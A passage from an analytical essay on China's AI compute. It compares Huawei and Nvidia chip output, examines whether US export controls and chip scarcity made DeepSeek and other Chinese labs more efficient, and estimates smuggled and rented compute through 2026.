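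McGuire reached his 4% by deliberately assuming twice as many chips as the high end of public estimates, to show that Huawei would remain far behind even then. Epoch AI's similar figure is its central estimate. Huawei would also remain far behind if SemiAnalysis's optimism about SMIC proved right. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that a 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. Five million 910Cs would therefore match three million H100s, or about 13% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

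### What more memory would do by 2028

Epoch AI's projection for 2028 separates the memory shortage from the weakness of Huawei's chips. It counts only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei and measures output in H100 equivalents, based on how fast each chip does low-precision arithmetic. The calculation multiplies two quantities:

- **Usable HBM** is the memory that ends up in finished chips, after manufacturing losses. Nvidia has 11 times as much as Huawei.
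- **Compute per gigabyte** is the processing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of that memory. Nvidia has about 9 times as much.

Nvidia's output is then 11 × 9, or 99, times Huawei's, so Huawei produces about 1% as much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its total would be eleven times the original amount, the same as Nvidia's, and its output would rise to 11/99, or about 11%, of Nvidia's. The whole remaining gap would come from Huawei's weaker chips.

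Smuggling on that scale would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. The calculation also assumes that SMIC could supply enough dies to use all the memory. The figure of 9 is uncertain because it assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028 will have 256 GB of memory. Early reports suggested about 1,000 GB, which would cut that chip's compute per gigabyte to roughly a quarter.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on total memory bandwidth, which is often what matters in inference. By that measure, its projected output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's, which is still small but three times the figure for arithmetic performance.

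### Linking many weaker chips

A common reply to such figures is that customers buy whole systems rather than single chips. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao accepts that Nvidia leads in single-chip performance, energy efficiency, software and memory supply, but argues that the important question is whether China can organise the chips it has into usable infrastructure.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks with fast optical links, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips in one rack. By Cunningham's conversion rate for 16-bit arithmetic, the 384 Ascends match 120 to 130 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or nearly two racks. But CloudMatrix draws about 559 kilowatts at peak load, almost four times as much as one Nvidia rack, so it needs more than twice the power for the same arithmetic. China has plenty of cheap electricity, which makes the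 extra power use easier to accept. The efficiency gap may also be shrinking. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300.

Large systems suit mixture-of-experts models because engineers can spread the experts over many chips. Huawei's next system will link up to 8,192 chips, but they can't all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

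The reply is strongest for a customer who already has the chips, because linking them makes each system more powerful but doesn't increase the supply. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 would make about 3,900 systems the size of CloudMatrix, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would fill about 82,000 racks.

### Which wall has moved more

The ecosystem barrier has changed more since Zhao described it in July 2025. A leading Chinese lab now serves users on Ascend chips and gives away the software for doing so, which Zhao did not anticipate in his October assessment. His judgement still holds for training leading models, at least until DeepSeek trains V5.

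The manufacturing constraint has eased much less. Huawei is making more chips and has found a substitute for some of its high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. When DeepSeek released V4, the software was ready for the Ascend 950 before Huawei could supply enough of the chips. DeepSeek warned customers that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting its service, and said it expected to cut prices sharply once Huawei shipped its new systems in volume.

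## Whether a shortage of chips makes Chinese AI firms more efficient

Chinese AI companies cannot get as many good chips as they want from Nvidia or Huawei, and Zhao thinks constraints of this kind have changed how these companies work. *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao 2026) contrasts American start-ups, which raise huge sums to advance the state of the art, with Chinese ones, which look for cheaper methods and for customers who will pay soon.

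Zhao starts from three premises. The first is that the infrastructure for training leading models is scarcer in China, though he mentions this only briefly and gives no figure. The second is that private capital is scarcer. AI start-ups raised about $9.3 billion in China in 2024 and $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly twelve times as much. State money fills only part of the gap, because Chinese government investment funds have historically paid out about half of what they promised. The third is that Chinese customers pay little. Consumers expect chatbots to be free, and China spends about $84 on software per employed person, compared with $2,284 in the United States.

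Zhao concludes that Chinese firms have good reason to design models that are cheap to run, build chips for inference rather than training, and put AI to work in industry early. He reports that 67% of Chinese industrial firms use AI in production, compared with 34% of comparable American firms. His evidence on chips is weaker, because he relies on Biren's share sale, which shows that investors liked a company focused on inference but not that such a company can make money.

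The premise about capital quickly became outdated. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised $7 billion and closed in June 2026, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, raised $3.5 billion that summer, according to Cunningham. Together the two rounds exceed what all Chinese AI start-ups raised in 2024. DeepSeek is unusual because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 40% of the money himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). American funding may also have grown just as fast. Still, the leading Chinese labs now have less reason to economise for lack of money alone.

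Zhao does not mention export controls in the essay, though a reader who knows about them may assume they are the reason training infrastructure is scarce. He attributes efficiency mostly to money and customers, and calls the cost of each token and each task "business variables".

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of Chinese AI often run together three claims:

1. Scarcity causes efficiency: companies with few chips find ways to do more with each one.
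2. Efficiency makes up for scarcity: those companies end up with models as good as they would have built with plenty of chips.
3. The export controls therefore fail.

Zhao argues that scarcity of both chips and money makes Chinese AI firms more efficient. He does not argue that this efficiency makes up for the effect of scarcity on model quality. He wrote that the United States still leads in frontier models, with Chinese models about seven months behind, but that China may be ahead in deployment. He draws no conclusion about the export controls.

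None of the claims follows from the one before it. A lab may become efficient because it has few chips and still do worse than it would have with many. Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek publishes most of its own, so an American lab can use them with far more chips. Even if a Chinese lab caught up with its American competitors, the controls might still have stopped it from overtaking them.

### What DeepSeek-V3 saved and why

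Zhao's example of efficient design is DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to the eight highest-scoring of 256 "experts", and one more expert handles every token. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

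DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training total as 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which would take 2,048 chips about 57 days. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, though it became famous as the price of a leading model. Cunningham estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the compute a lab uses to develop a large model today. If that held for V3, the full compute bill would have been $28 million or more.

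Nvidia made the H800 chip for China by slowing its links, so V3 offers a way to check how far US rules shaped a Chinese model. DeepSeek's engineers explained their choices in a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Its first author is Chenggang Zhao, not Poe Zhao.

| Method | What it does | What it saves or works around |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses 5.5% of the parameters for each token | Arithmetic |
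| 8-bit training (FP8) | Halves the memory that the weights take up and in theory doubles speed | Arithmetic and memory |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the model's stored record of earlier text to 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B | Memory in inference |
| Multi-token prediction | Drafts an extra token and then checks it, which makes writing 1.8 times as fast | Time in inference |
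| No tensor parallelism in training | Avoids splitting single calculations between chips | Slow links inside a machine |
| DualPipe | Sends data for one batch while computing another | Waiting for data from other machines |
| Node-limited routing | Sends each token to at most four machines instead of eight | Traffic between machines |

Any lab that cared about cost would have had reason to use the first four methods. Mixture of experts did not originate in China. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points to Google's GShard in 2020 and Mixtral in January 2024, both from companies that could buy any chips they wanted.

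Zhao and colleagues present the other three as answers to the H800's limits, but the connection is clearest for the decision to avoid tensor parallelism. In tensor parallelism, chips in the same machine share one calculation and constantly exchange results over the links that Nvidia had slowed. DualPipe and node-limited routing deal mainly with traffic between machines, which travels over network cards at 50 GB/s each. The H800's redesign had not slowed those cards, so a lab with unrestricted H100s would have met the same bottleneck. Before DualPipe, moving data took about as long as computing, so chips could have been idle half the time.

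The controls more clearly limited the number of chips DeepSeek used. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". This is direct evidence that the controls made compute scarce for DeepSeek, but weaker evidence that they caused V3's efficiency, because DeepSeek had other motives for using the methods that produced most of the savings.

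### What Liang Wenfeng says about the motive

Liang discussed those motives with investors in a nearly four-hour meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript at the time of their report, but 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, for China's *National Business Daily*, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed it to them.

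Liang said he pursued efficiency because his staff are ordinary people who want others to be able to afford AI, and because a lab with limited compute can train a larger model by using it more efficiently. He thought a purely commercial company had little reason to make its models so efficient, because low costs would leave it with less to charge for.

Zhao wrote that efficiency enlarges the market when customers are sensitive to price. That fits poorly with Liang's statement that demand for DeepSeek's models hardly responds to price any more. Liang said DeepSeek could double its prices without losing much use, or cut them without gaining much. Earlier price cuts may already have won over the customers Zhao had in mind. Even so, Liang gives most weight to the shortage of compute, the premise Zhao discusses least.

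Liang also claimed that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent lack DeepSeek's optimisations and have costs several times higher, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript. He had an interest in telling investors this. If he was right, a national shortage cannot fully explain DeepSeek's lower costs, since all three companies are subject to the same US rules. The comparison is consistent with a narrower argument, that the company with the fewest chips economises most, since Alibaba and Tencent are far larger and had built up their own data centres.

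LongCat 2.0, the model that the food-delivery company Meituan trained on Chinese chips, is better evidence than V3 that limited hardware shapes a model's design. Cunningham thinks Meituan built it around the weaknesses of those chips. The model processes only part of a long text at each step, and it looks up common word patterns in a large stored table instead of computing them. Meituan also grouped its machines into clusters with fast internal links, which it says raised training throughput by about 30%. A lab with plenty of Nvidia chips might have adopted some of these techniques to save money, but it would have had no reason to fit its model to chips with less memory than an H800.

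### How scarce compute has been

China's AI companies have had more compute than the series of bans suggests. The table gives compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H20s imported before the ban | about 220,000 | April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | end of 2025 |
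| Compute available to Chinese firms abroad | about 1 million (projected) | end of 2026 |
| DeepSeek's own stock | about 20,000 | May 2026 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H20s cost China almost $18 billion. The H20 figure implies about 1.5 million chips, since it takes nearly seven of them to match an H100 in arithmetic. That is more than the 300,000 to a million that people in the Chinese industry were estimating in July 2025. The H20 figure understates the chips' value for inference, where their fast memory matters more.

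Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much compute has been smuggled into China. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported missing in court cases and press investigations, and allows for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other starts from the number of sellers inside China and how much each handles. The combined estimate's median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

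Nanos and colleagues put the amount higher in December 2026, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. The two figures are hard to compare, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power and the later estimate includes most of another year. Nanos and colleagues base the 1.5 gigawatts on private data, but they also find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026 in public customs statistics. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so they infer from the high average price that many of the machines contain AI chips.

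Renting abroad is an even larger source of compute. Kok and colleagues cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the compute Chinese firms could rent in overseas data centres would grow from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The projection predates the November rule that restricted such rentals.

Zhao does not discuss H20 stockpiles, overseas rental or smuggling in his February essay. They matter more to the claim that efficiency makes up for scarcity than to the claim that scarcity causes efficiency. V3's low cost is based on the number of chip-hours it used, which would be the same however many smuggled chips China had. But chips that the controls were supposed to block help explain how Chinese labs as a group keep close to American ones. Washington could reduce such leaks with stricter enforcement, which makes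 them a different problem from engineering that overcomes the controls.

Compute was still scarce by American standards. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly what a single American lab, xAI, had at the time. That implies China as a whole held roughly 9%. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the smuggled total, and Liang said most of them had arrived in the previous month or two.

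### The shortage of late 2026

Chinese companies' reactions to the November rule suggest that efficiency cannot replace chips. Two days after the rule's release, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to compute could lengthen the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, and added, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Kok and colleagues, who report both statements, also found that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance. These forecasts and delays came within days of the rule, and nobody has yet measured its effect on a finished model.

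Beijing caused part of the chip shortage of late 2026, so the US controls don't account for all of it. In early November, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so they would have added almost as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

DeepSeek is the usual example of doing more with less, but Liang told investors that a lack of compute, not of will, had stopped the company from building larger models, according to 李 and 温. He estimated that the world's largest model uses about 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese models use tens of billions. He thought that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even with all its new funding. At Cunningham's ratio for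 training, eight to ten Ascends for each GB300, it would take at least 400,000 Ascends.

In this account, efficiency does not reduce the need for chips, because a more efficient method lets DeepSeek attempt a larger model that needs as many chips as before. Liang said he would buy as many as he could at a reasonable price, ideally spending the money within six months. Shan and Patel wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter. But by late November, buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

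The shortage also complicates a test Zhao proposed. He wrote that if the efficiency gains were real, the cost of useful AI work should fall steadily over the following six to twelve months, and prices should fall with it. Liang said DeepSeek had priced one model high at first because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of its original level. When a company has too few chips to serve everyone, its prices partly reflect the shortage and can stay high even while its methods improve.

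### The gap between Chinese and American models

In February, Zhao put the gap at about seven months. Liang's estimates ranged from six months to two years in a single talk in May, according to 凤凰网科技, and he summed up the position as two years behind with a twentieth of the American compute. He hoped to shorten the delay to six or even three months, still with only a fraction of the American compute. Cunningham notes that Western commentators have described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a frontier-class model, but that judgement concerns one model and does not measure the gap in months.

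If the description is fair, Moonshot achieved this with fairly little compute. Cunningham estimates that K3's main training run took about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations often used as a mark of frontier training, assuming that K3 learned from as much text as LongCat. That is the best evidence for the claim that efficiency makes up for scarcity, and Chinese designs have become leaner. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek V4 about 3%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek V3. But Moonshot trained K3 months before the new rule took effect on 19 November, so its performance is not evidence of how Chinese labs will do with less overseas compute. Cunningham also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek still seemed to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot is among the companies most exposed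 to the shortage, because it would have to rent computing power from its rivals.
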